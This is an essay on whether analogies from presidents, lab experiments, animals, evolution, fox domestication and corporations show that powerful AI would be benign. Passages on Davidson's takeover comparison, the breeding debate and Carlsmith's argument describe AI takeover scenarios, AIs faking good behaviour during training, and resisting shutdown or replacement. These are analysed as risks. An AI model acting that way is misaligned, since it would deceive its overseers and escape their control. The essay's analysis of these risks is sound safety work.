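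None of the 60 attempts involved openly ignoring the constitution. In 40 cases the main strategy was to amend it. Other presidents had a new constitution written and claimed that it reset their term count, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the term limit, installed a successor they hoped to control, or delayed the election. Someone watching only for broken rules would have missed all 60 attempts, and someone testing an AI for power-seeking could make the same mistake.

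### Who gets to be president

Ordinary people are probably less likely to cling to office than the term-limit figures suggest, because a person usually has to want power a great deal and pursue it for years to become president.

The exaggeration could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people would try to overstay if they were president, and that these people are 20 times as likely as others to get the job. They would then make up 29% of presidents, close to what Versteeg and colleagues observed, even though 98% of the population would hand over power on time. All the successful overstayers were men, which fits Pinker's view of where the urge to dominate comes from, but few presidents are women.

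Selection can also work in the other direction, because voters and parties try to avoid would-be tyrants. The figures would also look the same if presidents started out no more power-hungry than anyone else and power changed them. If selection is the cause, AI developers need to worry about which systems gain influence and whether competition favours the most ambitious ones. But if power changes those who hold it, even a system with a good record could behave worse once it had control.

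### Power handed out in a laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by choosing who gets power. In the simplest method, the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept whatever is left. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything. In a 2011 meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, Engel found that 64% of dictators gave something away. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, puts the average share left to the other player at about 27.5%.

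That is evidence of restraint by disposition, because the recipient can do nothing in return. But how much dictators give depends a lot on how the experimenter sets up the choice. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to reproduce published research, records a 2014 re-analysis of Engel's data by Zhang and Ortmann. They confirmed most of his results, but they found that dictators give less when they may also take money from the other player, whereas Engel had found no significant difference. Some dictators who would otherwise give a little apparently stop giving when they can take.

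Flage studied a variant in which the money starts out with the recipient and the dictator chooses how much to take. Across 39 experiments and 7,262 decisions, dictators left the recipient about 35.5%, which is more generous than in the standard game. People seem to hesitate to take what already belongs to somebody else. So none of these percentages alone measures how kind a typical person is. The stakes are also usually small, and participants have no special power once the experiment ends.

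In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues appointed some participants as leaders and let them decide what they and their followers would earn. Leaders could pay themselves more at the followers' expense, but every five units they gained cost the followers six, so the group as a whole lost. The researchers varied leaders' power by changing how many followers they had and how many options they had for dividing the money.

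Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a simple model:

Satisfaction = L + l·x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the money the leader starts with, x is how much the leader takes, l is the gain from each unit taken, and n is the most that people regard as justified. Taking up to n causes the leader no discomfort, but each unit beyond n causes discomfort c(p), which depends on the leader's power p. A leader therefore takes more than n only if l is larger than c(p). The researchers predicted that the discomfort would shrink as power grew, so that powerful leaders would go further beyond the norm.

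In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers made more corrupt decisions, and so did leaders with more options. The experimenters had chosen the leaders, so ambition could not explain the difference. Leaders with more options also faced more tempting rewards, so weaker consciences may not fully explain their decisions.

In the second study, 240 participants said how a responsible leader should behave and then made repeated decisions. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored as more honest on a personality questionnaire behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to test an agent's character before giving it power, because the questionnaire predicted only how leaders behaved at first.

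Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, reported on a later study that linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. This is consistent with the earlier hormone result, but the later study did not repeat the experiment with appointed leaders. The first study also found, without reference to hormones, that more power went with more corruption, so an AI's lack of testosterone may be less reassuring than Pinker might think.

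### Animals

The gap in power between people and animals is much wider than the gap between presidents and citizens. Farm animals can't vote, sue or protest, so the people who keep them face very few outside restraints. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food each year, often after controlling almost everything about the animals' lives. Very few of those people are sadists, and many would be upset to see someone kick a dog, but they want affordable food.

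By the standard of this debate, most people are benign towards other people but not towards farm animals. If an AI treated humans the way a decent person treats chickens, the result would be catastrophic even if the AI hated no one.

Most species fare better because people hardly think about them. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and nobody tries to harm plankton. But neglect is safe only for a species that has nothing people want. Many rainforest animals have died out because people wanted the land, though nobody wished them harm. People now protect bees because bees pollinate crops, but that protection lasts only until people can replace them cheaply.

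Defenders of the human example reply that people do care about others who have far less power than they do. Parents have almost total control over a baby and usually devote themselves to it. Pet owners spend money on animals that will never earn it back. Vegans give up foods they may enjoy for the sake of animals they will never meet.

These cases refute the claim that concern for others requires rough equality of power. They also show that a generally intelligent mind can value much weaker beings for their own sake. They do not show that such minds usually do, and each case has an explanation that may not apply to AI. Parents evolved a strong tendency to love their children, and people have bred pets for centuries to be appealing. Vegans are the best example, because neither kinship nor breeding explains their concern for battery hens, but they are a small minority.

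In the discussion of Turner and Pope's proposal to study how people come to have their values, a vegan participant argued that the few people who care about animals are enough to learn from. Developers, on this argument, need to align only one artificial mind with the interests of the weak, not a whole civilisation of evolved creatures, and could work out how these rare people came to care. The participant saw animals as mattering as much as human children, and suspected that parental instinct was the reason. Studying such people is a sensible research plan, but relying on them means giving up the claim that kindness to the weak is normal.

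One participant in that discussion offered another, less encouraging explanation. Strong people have a reason to support rules that protect the weak, since anyone can fall ill and need them. Once such rules exist, they tend to spread to people who never had any power. An AI that did not expect to ever be weak would lack the original reason to support them. The same participant doubted that someone who had held all the power in the world since childhood, and had learned to settle every conflict by destroying the opposition, would care much about others. One of Turner and Pope's defenders agreed that such a person probably would not.

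### A human dictator or an AI one

If people become less trustworthy as they gain power, an AI that seized control might be no worse than a person who did. Tom Davidson makes this case in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), where he compares an AI that takes over with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, which published the piece and studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls it a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its conclusions.

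Davidson thinks today's models are, on average, nicer, more patient and more honest than people because of how they are trained. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still rewards it to some extent. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and can monitor a model far more closely than society can monitor a person.

But Davidson rightly wants to compare the sort of AI that would seize power with the sort of person who would, rather than a random AI with a random person, and he recognizes that this could reverse the result. We know roughly how much people's values vary but much less about what a future AI's values will be, and that extra uncertainty makes the bad end of the range of possible AI values worse.

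Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose we measure moral character on a scale where people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Our estimate for a future AI has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, both distributions are bell curves, and any agent below −2 seizes power. The average person who seizes power is then at about −2.4, and the average AI that does so is at about −3.6, even though we expect the AI to have better character than the average person.

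Davidson then argues that this picture is misleading, because whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An agent with excellent goals might still take over to achieve them. So an AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction, but would be only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

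A human takeover, by contrast, is evidence about the person's character. Davidson expects a would-be world dictator to be high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, and possibly vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He allows that such people often behave badly to get ahead, and might have less reason to once they had everything. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid stupid and very harmful mistakes, although a dictator who took an AI's advice could avoid them too. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

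Davidson raises one of the main problems himself. Future models may do most of their later training on automated tasks, such as programming and research, that are scored on success rather than kindness. That could produce drives such as a strong desire to solve hard problems or an aversion to falling behind schedule. An AI with those drives might fill the future with things of almost no value to people. Davidson suggests training such models in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and where their score would depend partly on human values.

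Readers on LessWrong pressed this point in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought Davidson would be right if developers kept to imitation plus a little training for good behaviour, but expected them to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which would make alignment harder. Another added that reinforcement learning routinely produces goals quite different from the ones the trainers wanted. Davidson had argued that AI would at least care about things people can understand, but this second reader saw no reason to expect that of goals learned by accident. (Other kinds of training can go wrong in a similar way. An image classifier trained on labelled pictures to recognise tumours learned instead to recognise the rulers that doctors place beside them.)

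A second objection is that an AI with unintended goals might have no use for people, whereas even a cruel dictator usually wants something from them, if only their fear. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and as long as people survive, a dictator's regime might improve or fall.

One commenter replied that we don't know what a person with unlimited power would do, because nobody has ever had it. Hitler needed the cooperation of his inner circle and his supporters. A dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might let most of humanity die. This is a good reason not to take much comfort from past tyrants. Still, people seem to have a deep desire for human company, and we have no comparable reason to expect it in an AI whose goals came about by accident. The objection about extinction therefore seems to me stronger than the reply.

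The hardest objection for Davidson is to his starting point. Several readers doubted that a model's good behaviour in training reveals much about its values. They argued that an AI clever enough to take over would also be clever enough to behave well until it had the chance, whatever it wanted, so training would reward every such AI alike. One reader compared Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to an alien that lands on Earth and realises that people will kill it if it isn't nice.

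A defender asked what evidence there was that Claude would turn nasty if someone fooled it into thinking it ruled the world. The defender also argued that anyone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that role. Another reader answered that having just taken over the world is so unlike anything in training that good behaviour up to then might not continue. A test in which a model merely believes it is in charge would help settle this, but only if the model couldn't tell it was a test.

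## Minds shaped by evolution and by breeding

The dispute over Claude is partly about whether training a mind to score well on something makes it want that thing. AI training is too recent to settle this. Natural selection and animal breeding have shaped minds for far longer, and some writers see the results as evidence that selection can produce capable minds that still do what they were selected for.

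### Condoms and head counts

One pessimistic argument treats humans as an example of failed alignment. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, but Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, points out that they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When people became clever enough to reason about spreading their genes, they didn't adopt that as their goal, and they invented condoms. An AI might likewise pick up goals that merely coincided with the intended one during training, and drop the intended one as soon as it could.

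Jacob Cannell quotes this argument in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* and draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that human minds were not a failure for evolution, because human genes have been, by his estimate, more than 10,000 times as successful as one would expect for a typical species of great ape. He accuses Soares of criticising one part of a design while ignoring how well the whole performs. Appetite, lust and love of children all push people to reproduce, and some people consciously want descendants, as noble families obsessed with their bloodlines did. Any of these motives can fail in one person without endangering the species. If they began to fail in most people, the genes of those who still wanted children would spread.

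In Cannell's analogy, humanity takes the place of evolution and AI takes the place of human minds. An AI that served us as well as our minds have served our genes would not drive us extinct, and might give us far more of what we want than we have ever had.

His critics objected that he had used the wrong measure of success. Evolution intends nothing, so its "goal" is shorthand for whatever selection favours. One commenter argued that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes in the same population, whether or not the population grows. Suppose that carriers of a gene leave 5% more offspring than other members of their species, but that the gene also lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads, by 10% once they all have it. In a simple model, the gene goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. By then, each generation is about 5.5% smaller than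 the one before, so the population halves roughly every 12 generations and the species may die out.

Cannell replied that species with such genes lose out to other species in the long run, and that organisms have evolved many defences against genes that spread even though they harm the organism. The commenter accepted that selection between species happens, but said that nearly all selection happens within species. Standard evolutionary theory supports the commenter on this point.

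Judged by the relative frequency of their genes, people fail constantly and often knowingly. In *A lot of people want kids*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, and that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, without changing the child's personality. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted to accept it, which suggests that parents care about their children, not their genes.

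Another commenter pointed out that human history so far fits many different goals equally well. Evolution might be "for" copies of human DNA molecules, copies of DNA including those in accurate computer simulations, or copies of anything that does the same job as DNA. If everyone took the treatment, the result would be a total failure by one of these standards and a complete success by another.

| Goal attributed to evolution | How humans have done so far |
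|---|---|
| Keep the species from dying out | Well |
| Make many copies of human genes | Far better than other great apes, though far below what people could manage if they tried |
| Make each person's genes more common relative to other people's | Badly, whenever people choose to have fewer children than they could |
| Make people who want above all to spread their genes | Badly, with a few possible exceptions |

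Cannell dismissed the futuristic cases as speculation and said that a prediction of human extinction can't serve as evidence in an argument for that same prediction. That is fair, and he is also right that humans have not been a catastrophe for their genes. But people trying to align an AI can't choose the description of their goal after seeing the result. They want particular things for particular people, and success by some other measure would not satisfy them, even if that measure had agreed with theirs during training.

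The commenter who listed the possible goals doubted that we can learn much from evolution about the odds for AI. A single update to the human genome takes about 20 years, while AI training adjusts a model every second or so. A brain's learning during one lifetime is a closer comparison. The commenter would not estimate how often training fails catastrophically without knowing the learning algorithm. They guessed about 50% for the algorithms they expected developers to use for human-level AI, assuming no special effort to align it.

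Another problem with using humans as the good example is that an agent can be aligned with whatever made it without being benign. The enormous human population that Cannell counts as success looks like a takeover from the perspective of other species. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals.

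### Survival as evidence

Cannell concedes that we would not be here to discuss this if evolving intelligence had usually ended in disaster. This is the observer selection effect mentioned earlier.

Suppose that intelligence evolves on a great many planets. On some of them, a mind bent on domination wipes out all other potential observers and leaves none of its own. Under a mild hypothesis this happens on 1% of planets, and under a harsh one it happens on 90%. Either way, some planets have survivors, and all of those survivors find that their own planet escaped. The mere fact that somebody survived therefore doesn't favour the mild hypothesis.

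Some philosophers think we can infer more than that from our existence. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who might have existed, so a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to how many observers it predicts. If surviving planets have equal populations, the mild hypothesis predicts 9.9 times as many observers as the harsh one (0.99 planets' worth versus 0.10), so our existence favours it by 9.9 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should then be about 91% confident in the mild hypothesis.

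An example from the philosopher John Leslie makes this reasoning attractive. A prisoner faces fifty marksmen, hears the shots, and finds that they all missed. The prisoner couldn't have lived to observe the other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. The planets differ in one respect, because the prisoner existed before the shots, while the absent observers never existed.

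The assumption also has a consequence that many people find absurd. If two theories of the universe fit the data equally well but one predicts a trillion times as many observers, the assumption favours that theory by a trillion to one before anyone has done an experiment. This disagreement is not settled, and the 10-to-1 figure is only as reliable as the assumption. Even if the figure is right, it covers only how often evolved minds had wiped out potential observers by now, not what they might do later.

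Cannell's better argument concerns failures that observers could see. A species that stopped reproducing because it became too intelligent would die out and leave its planet free for others, and a later species could dig up its remains. He imagines finding the ruins of cities built by ancestors of elephants, or evidence of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished. We have found nothing of the kind. Observer selection doesn't explain this absence, because such failures would not have prevented us from existing.

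The absence of traces counts against a history in which many species on Earth became as intelligent as people and died out as a result. But we would see the same absence whether such species rarely failed or never existed. As a commenter pointed out, human-level intelligence may be rare, or the first species to reach it may change the planet so much that no second one can. We also know of no earlier technological species that succeeded, so there may have been none at all. The closest candidate is the Neanderthals, who made tools and died out. But they disappeared as modern humans spread through their territory, so a loss of interest in children is probably not the explanation.

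### Tame foxes

One participant in the debate over Cannell's essay suggested measuring evolutionary success by total body mass. By that measure, only cattle do better than humans, because people breed them for food. Breeding is in one way a better comparison for AI training than wild evolution, because somebody chooses the goal in advance and checks the results against it.

The best-known example began in Siberia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes, starting with 30 males and 100 females. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Every month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers graded the foxes at seven or eight months. Foxes that fled or bit went into Class III, those that tolerated handling but showed no friendliness went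 into Class II, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people went into Class I. In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands.

The researchers selected the foxes only for tameness. In the years before Trut wrote, typically no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females bred. The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed most of them only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from their genes. They also swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos, and estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

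| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th (1999) | 70 to 80% |

The figure for the sixth generation comes from *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a later account in Scientific American, which puts the share at the time of writing at about 70%. Progress therefore seems to have levelled off after 1999. The 1999 figure may also have slightly overstated progress. The Russian economic crisis had just forced the institute to cut the herd from 700 foxes to 100, and Trut does not say how the staff chose which to keep.

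These shares show how often the process works, which a single tame fox could not. A 1922 photograph shows a Canadian fur farmer, Leo Frank, holding a tame silver fox. It proves that tame foxes were possible 37 years before Belyaev started, but it doesn't show how to get more of them. Belyaev and Trut counted all their foxes, not just the tame ones, so we know that a pup from the tenth generation had an 18% chance of being elite. The share also rose with continued selection, which is a good reason to credit the breeding.

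The result bears on the earlier question of whether picking the best of an existing group can take you much beyond it. At the rates Trut gives, each generation of foxes went through about 3.4 bits of selection on average, or around 100 bits over thirty generations. Picking out one person in 1,000 takes about ten. Each round also mixed the genes of the chosen foxes, so breeders could get animals friendlier than any they had begun with, without knowing which genes were involved. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make a mind benign before understanding how it works.

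A fox must be more than benign to earn the elite grade, since an indifferent fox that bites nobody is also benign. Trut writes that the aggression of the herd's wild ancestors had entirely disappeared, but she was describing behaviour towards people. When researchers put several pups in an enclosure with a handler, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for attention. The researchers got the trait they tested for and had no reason to expect kindness in general.

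### Where the foxes came from

Belyaev began his domestication experiment with farm-bred foxes, though popular accounts often say he turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces his animals back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late 1800s. The Russian industry started in 1928 with 65 pairs. All 24 foxes in a genetic study of the experiment's animals had maternal ancestry from Canada. The farm foxes were already unusually friendly, and Belyaev picked particularly calm ones.

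None of this shows that Belyaev or Trut hid anything. Trut had already written that the founders came mostly from a fur farm in Estonia and were tamer than their wild relatives. Belyaev had also described them accurately, though he confusingly called the unselected foxes "wild controls". But the success rate of 18% elite foxes in ten generations also depended on some seventy years of earlier captive breeding, during which foxes that couldn't cope with people or cages left few descendants.

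Attempts that started with wild animals went worse. Most foxes caught for the early fur trade would not breed in captivity, and the females often ate their young. Belyaev's group also tried river otters, but only eight of the 50 they caught contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues report that the researchers gave up. Rats that already lived near people did better and changed noticeably within 13 generations.

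The starting material therefore matters for AI. Breeders can quickly make a trait more common if it already exists in the population, but they may wait a very long time for one that doesn't. Developers who train a language model to be helpful are in a position similar to Belyaev's, because the model has already learned a lot of friendly behaviour from human text. A system trained from scratch by reinforcement learning might be more like an otter, with little friendly behaviour to build on.

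Lord and colleagues also doubt the more famous claim that selecting the foxes for tameness alone produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Several of these traits already existed on the Canadian farms. White patches appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but a gap like that can arise by chance in such small populations. Critics writing in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins, but thought the criteria for a domestication trait were too strict. If selection for friendliness does bring unrelated changes, AI developers should expect surprises too, and probably more harmful ones.

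### Will AI evolve to be selfish?

LeCun and Zador, like Pinker, took comfort in the fact that AI did not evolve by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks it will. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, because there are many different models, new ones build on old ones, and customers and developers copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

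Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it has selfish feelings. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals will adopt whichever agents are most effective. An agent that breaks the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that never does, and an agent that is hard to switch off stays in use longer. New generations of AI can also arrive much faster than new generations of animals.

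Boudry and Friederich agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders kill or sterilise dogs that attack people, and most dogs are meek as a result. Blind selection in the wild favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, but a breeder can favour the opposite. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems get built, copied and released, so AI is domesticated as sheep are, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting its rivals. The main pressure on AI is to please people. A paper that takes their side, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), describes the result as submissive and even sycophantic, and treats chatbots that encourage people's delusions as a greater concern than chatbots that try to rule people.

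Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed lethal AI in the same way. They also accept that AI could "go feral" by copying itself without human supervision. If such systems then competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect the ruthless ones to win, as Hendrycks does.

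A small calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that a corner-cutting AI spreads w times as fast as an honest one because it gets better results, and that developers catch and discard a fraction c of the corner-cutters in each generation. The ratio of corner-cutters to honest AIs is then multiplied each time by

w × (1 − c)

If w is 1.2, developers must catch more than one in six corner-cutters to stop them from spreading. If developers catch half, the corner-cutters almost disappear within ten generations. If they catch only a tenth, corner-cutters that start as 1% of the population make up about a third of it after fifty generations. In effect, Boudry and Friederich expect c to be high and w to be low because customers dislike dangerous products, whereas Hendrycks expects competition to raise w and lower c. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents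 a more elaborate model with an intermediate result. In this model, an AI lineage that serves people makes fewer copies of itself in the short run but strengthens the people who support it, and selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour over either alone.

Boudry and Friederich offer aviation and nuclear power as evidence that competition need not make technology more dangerous. Both industries became much safer, and security failures helped to bankrupt Pan Am after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988. Both are good examples of high c. But plane crashes are hard to miss, they kill a few hundred people at most, and investigators can usually work out what went wrong. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor can and that engineers understand it less well. They answer that traditional breeders knew nothing about genes either, and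 still got the animals they wanted.

Their case is weakest on deception. A clever AI might work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it was already selfish, which makes the argument circular. But it is circular only if selfishness has to come from natural selection. Carlsmith argues that an AI with almost any unintended goal has a reason to avoid being replaced, and therefore a reason to look tame. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside as beyond their paper's scope. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) reports that Friederich became less worried about evolution but remained worried about other routes to catastrophe. Their paper is a good reply to Hendrycks, but not a general case for expecting benign AI.

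### Breeding something cleverer than the breeder

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised a different objection to the comparison with domestication. Farmers select for traits like milk yield or coat colour, which don't affect whether they can control the animal, but developers select AI for greater intelligence, which reduces the advantage that lets them control it. Boudry quotes this objection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that these now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

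That shows that skill at one task doesn't bring with it a wish to dominate. But a chess program evaluates only moves on a board. It has no representation of the person who can unplug it and no move that would affect that person, so it couldn't resist control whatever its motives were. The concern is about systems that plan in the same world as their operators. Boudry also argues, in *What Does AI Want?*, that today's AI has no drives of its own and would sit idle forever if nobody asked it anything. One reader replied that this was true of the chatbots of a year earlier, but that AI agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods.

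The fox experiment depended on the foxes being less intelligent than the people testing them. The foxes hadn't worked out that biters don't get to breed, so their behaviour at the cage door was a fair sample of their behaviour in general, and researchers could select on it without looking inside the fox. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry predict that developers will also have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour. Boudry agrees, and repeats that breeders have always worked that way. But breeders have only worked with animals that didn't understand the test. If an AI does understand it, selecting for tame behaviour could favour either real tameness or a good imitation of it, and we can't tell which from the breeders' success rate.

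Failures were also safe in the fox experiment. Even in the tenth generation, more than four-fifths of the pups fell short of the elite, but the worst they could do was bite. Belyaev and Trut could therefore breed 45,000 foxes and learn from the disappointing ones. With an AI that could take control if it wanted to, even one failure might do unacceptable harm.

The tame foxes' good behaviour also depended partly on their circumstances. Several escaped over the years and stayed away for days, but all of them came back. Trut adds that they probably couldn't have survived in the wild, so we can't tell from their return whether they liked people or were just hungry. An AI more capable than its makers might not depend on them in this way.

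Breeding doesn't always change animals that deeply either. Boudry himself notes that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still sometimes bite, and cattle still fight for their lives unless the slaughterman stuns them first. He thinks AI may be easier in this respect because it never had a survival instinct to breed out. That seems right about instincts, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's argument.

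Nobody knows how long people will go on controlling how AI systems are bred. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will at first decide which systems get computing power, but that AI systems will increasingly design their own successors. Müller and his co-authors see early signs of this in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write altered versions, and keeps the promising ones. Boudry replies that people still set the coding tests that decide which versions survive. Both sides regard blind selection among AIs as dangerous, and it produced parasites and deception in earlier experiments with simple self-copying programs. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) describes the dispute as one about how close that danger is. Müller and his co-authors want people to keep complete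 control over AI reproduction. Boudry thinks they exaggerate the urgency, but would also ban the release of self-replicating agents.

If some AI did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of humanity. Parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they feed on. He mentions an exception in a footnote, where he says early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks this happened because the animals were far less intelligent than the humans who hunted them, and expects that feral AIs would instead have to compete with domesticated ones. People would then be relying on AIs they had bred to be tame, which might by then be too clever for them to test.

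## Companies and states

Companies can do things no single person could, whereas breeders work with animals less capable than themselves. Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents, and added that few people recognise this. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and cared more about making companies behave responsibly. Other writers use companies to test the case for worrying about AI, because companies pursue goals, many are far more powerful than any individual, and none has destroyed humanity.

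### One word changed

Grace took what she considers the basic argument that AI will bring catastrophe and replaced "AI" with "corporation". Without some of its details, her version runs roughly like this:

1. A corporation probably pursues goals, because pursuing goals is profitable.
2. Those goals would probably be terrible for people if the corporation had enough power. Nobody knows how to write down human values in full, or how to make a corporation stick to a particular goal. A simple goal like maximising revenue works well until the corporation has enough influence to pursue it in ways that blatantly harm society.
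3. Corporations are more capable than individual people. If most of them have bad goals, they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gather power and resources until people no longer control the future.

Each premise about corporations seems about as plausible as the matching one about AI. Grace agrees that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but people don't generally expect those problems to end humanity. If some feature makes corporations safe and AI lacks it, the argument about AI should include that feature. She suggests that corporations may be safe because they are made of people, aren't intelligent enough, or aren't coherent enough. In a shorter list of counterarguments from 2024, AI Impacts likewise wrote that "we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk".

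This kind of argument is useful for exposing a missing premise. Suppose an engineer predicts that a new bridge will collapse because it is made of steel, carries heavy lorries and was built by the lowest bidder. If a hundred bridges that fit this description still stand, the engineer hasn't given enough reason to expect a collapse. The new bridge may still collapse for a reason the engineer left out, such as cracked girders. Grace doesn't claim to have shown that AI is safe. She calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

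The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also compared AI with companies, in an article arguing that technology billionaires who fear a ruthless AI are imagining something that behaves like their own businesses. Scott Alexander took this as an attempt to show that the fears were absurd, and replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He said this was like concluding that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because it would resemble a star. Alexander does accept one similarity, that both companies and future AIs may know what people value without having any reason to act on it. Some of his readers thought he had misread Chiang, who was warning about capitalism and had little to say about AI either way. According to the video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, people who accept the comparison tend to disagree along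 political lines about what follows from it, and some conclude that corporations need much tighter control.

Our survival so far is also only weak evidence that companies pose no existential risk. Large shareholder-owned companies have existed for a little over four centuries. If they had a 10% chance of ending civilisation in each century, the chance of surviving four would still be 0.9^4, or about 66%. Allowing for observer selection weakens the evidence further. Confidence that companies won't end humanity therefore has to come mainly from knowing what constrains them.

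### What holds companies back

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article for the online reference work Arbital, Yudkowsky says he thinks companies have many of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous, including planning, understanding the wider world and deceiving people. But he sees several reasons why they are less dangerous than a superintelligence.

The people inside a company can refuse to go along with its plans. Yudkowsky says that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, but that even a tobacco firm consists of people who would object to being killed for the sake of its goals. Staff also have private interests that can conflict with the company's. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, it would get much of the benefit, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. An AI has no such staff, which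 makes it more dangerous than a company with the same goals. This difference matters less while the AI still needs people to run its data centres and carry out its plans, because they can refuse too. Refusal also protects outsiders only from things that staff object to doing, and tobacco firms had no trouble finding people to sell cigarettes.

Companies are also no more intelligent than their best members at many tasks. As Yudkowsky points out, if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have chosen its strongest player but couldn't have combined thousands of weaker players into a champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of people from around the world who voted on their moves. Companies do far better when they can divide up the work, and no single Boeing engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. Yudkowsky thinks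 that strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster. An AI could run faster, and might become more intelligent in ways that hiring can't achieve, so this difference makes advanced AI more dangerous too. But Grace adds that people and companies will have AI tools of their own, so an AI agent would need an advantage over people equipped with those tools.

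The effect of coherence is harder to judge. An agent is coherent to the extent that its choices all serve the same goals. Companies often fall short because their employees want different things. Yudkowsky notes that companies sometimes fight to survive and sometimes behave as if their executives were lazy. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. He suspects this is because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. He expects a superintelligence to be much more coherent and able to run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

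Grace is less sure that AI will be like that. She describes a range of systems, from an ordinary thermostat to one that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. People may prefer to buy systems nearer the thermostat, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. A system could act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable without trying to reorganise the world for Walmart's sake. If most AI turns out this way, it may be no more coherent than a company, and its coherence would then give little reason to fear it more than a company.

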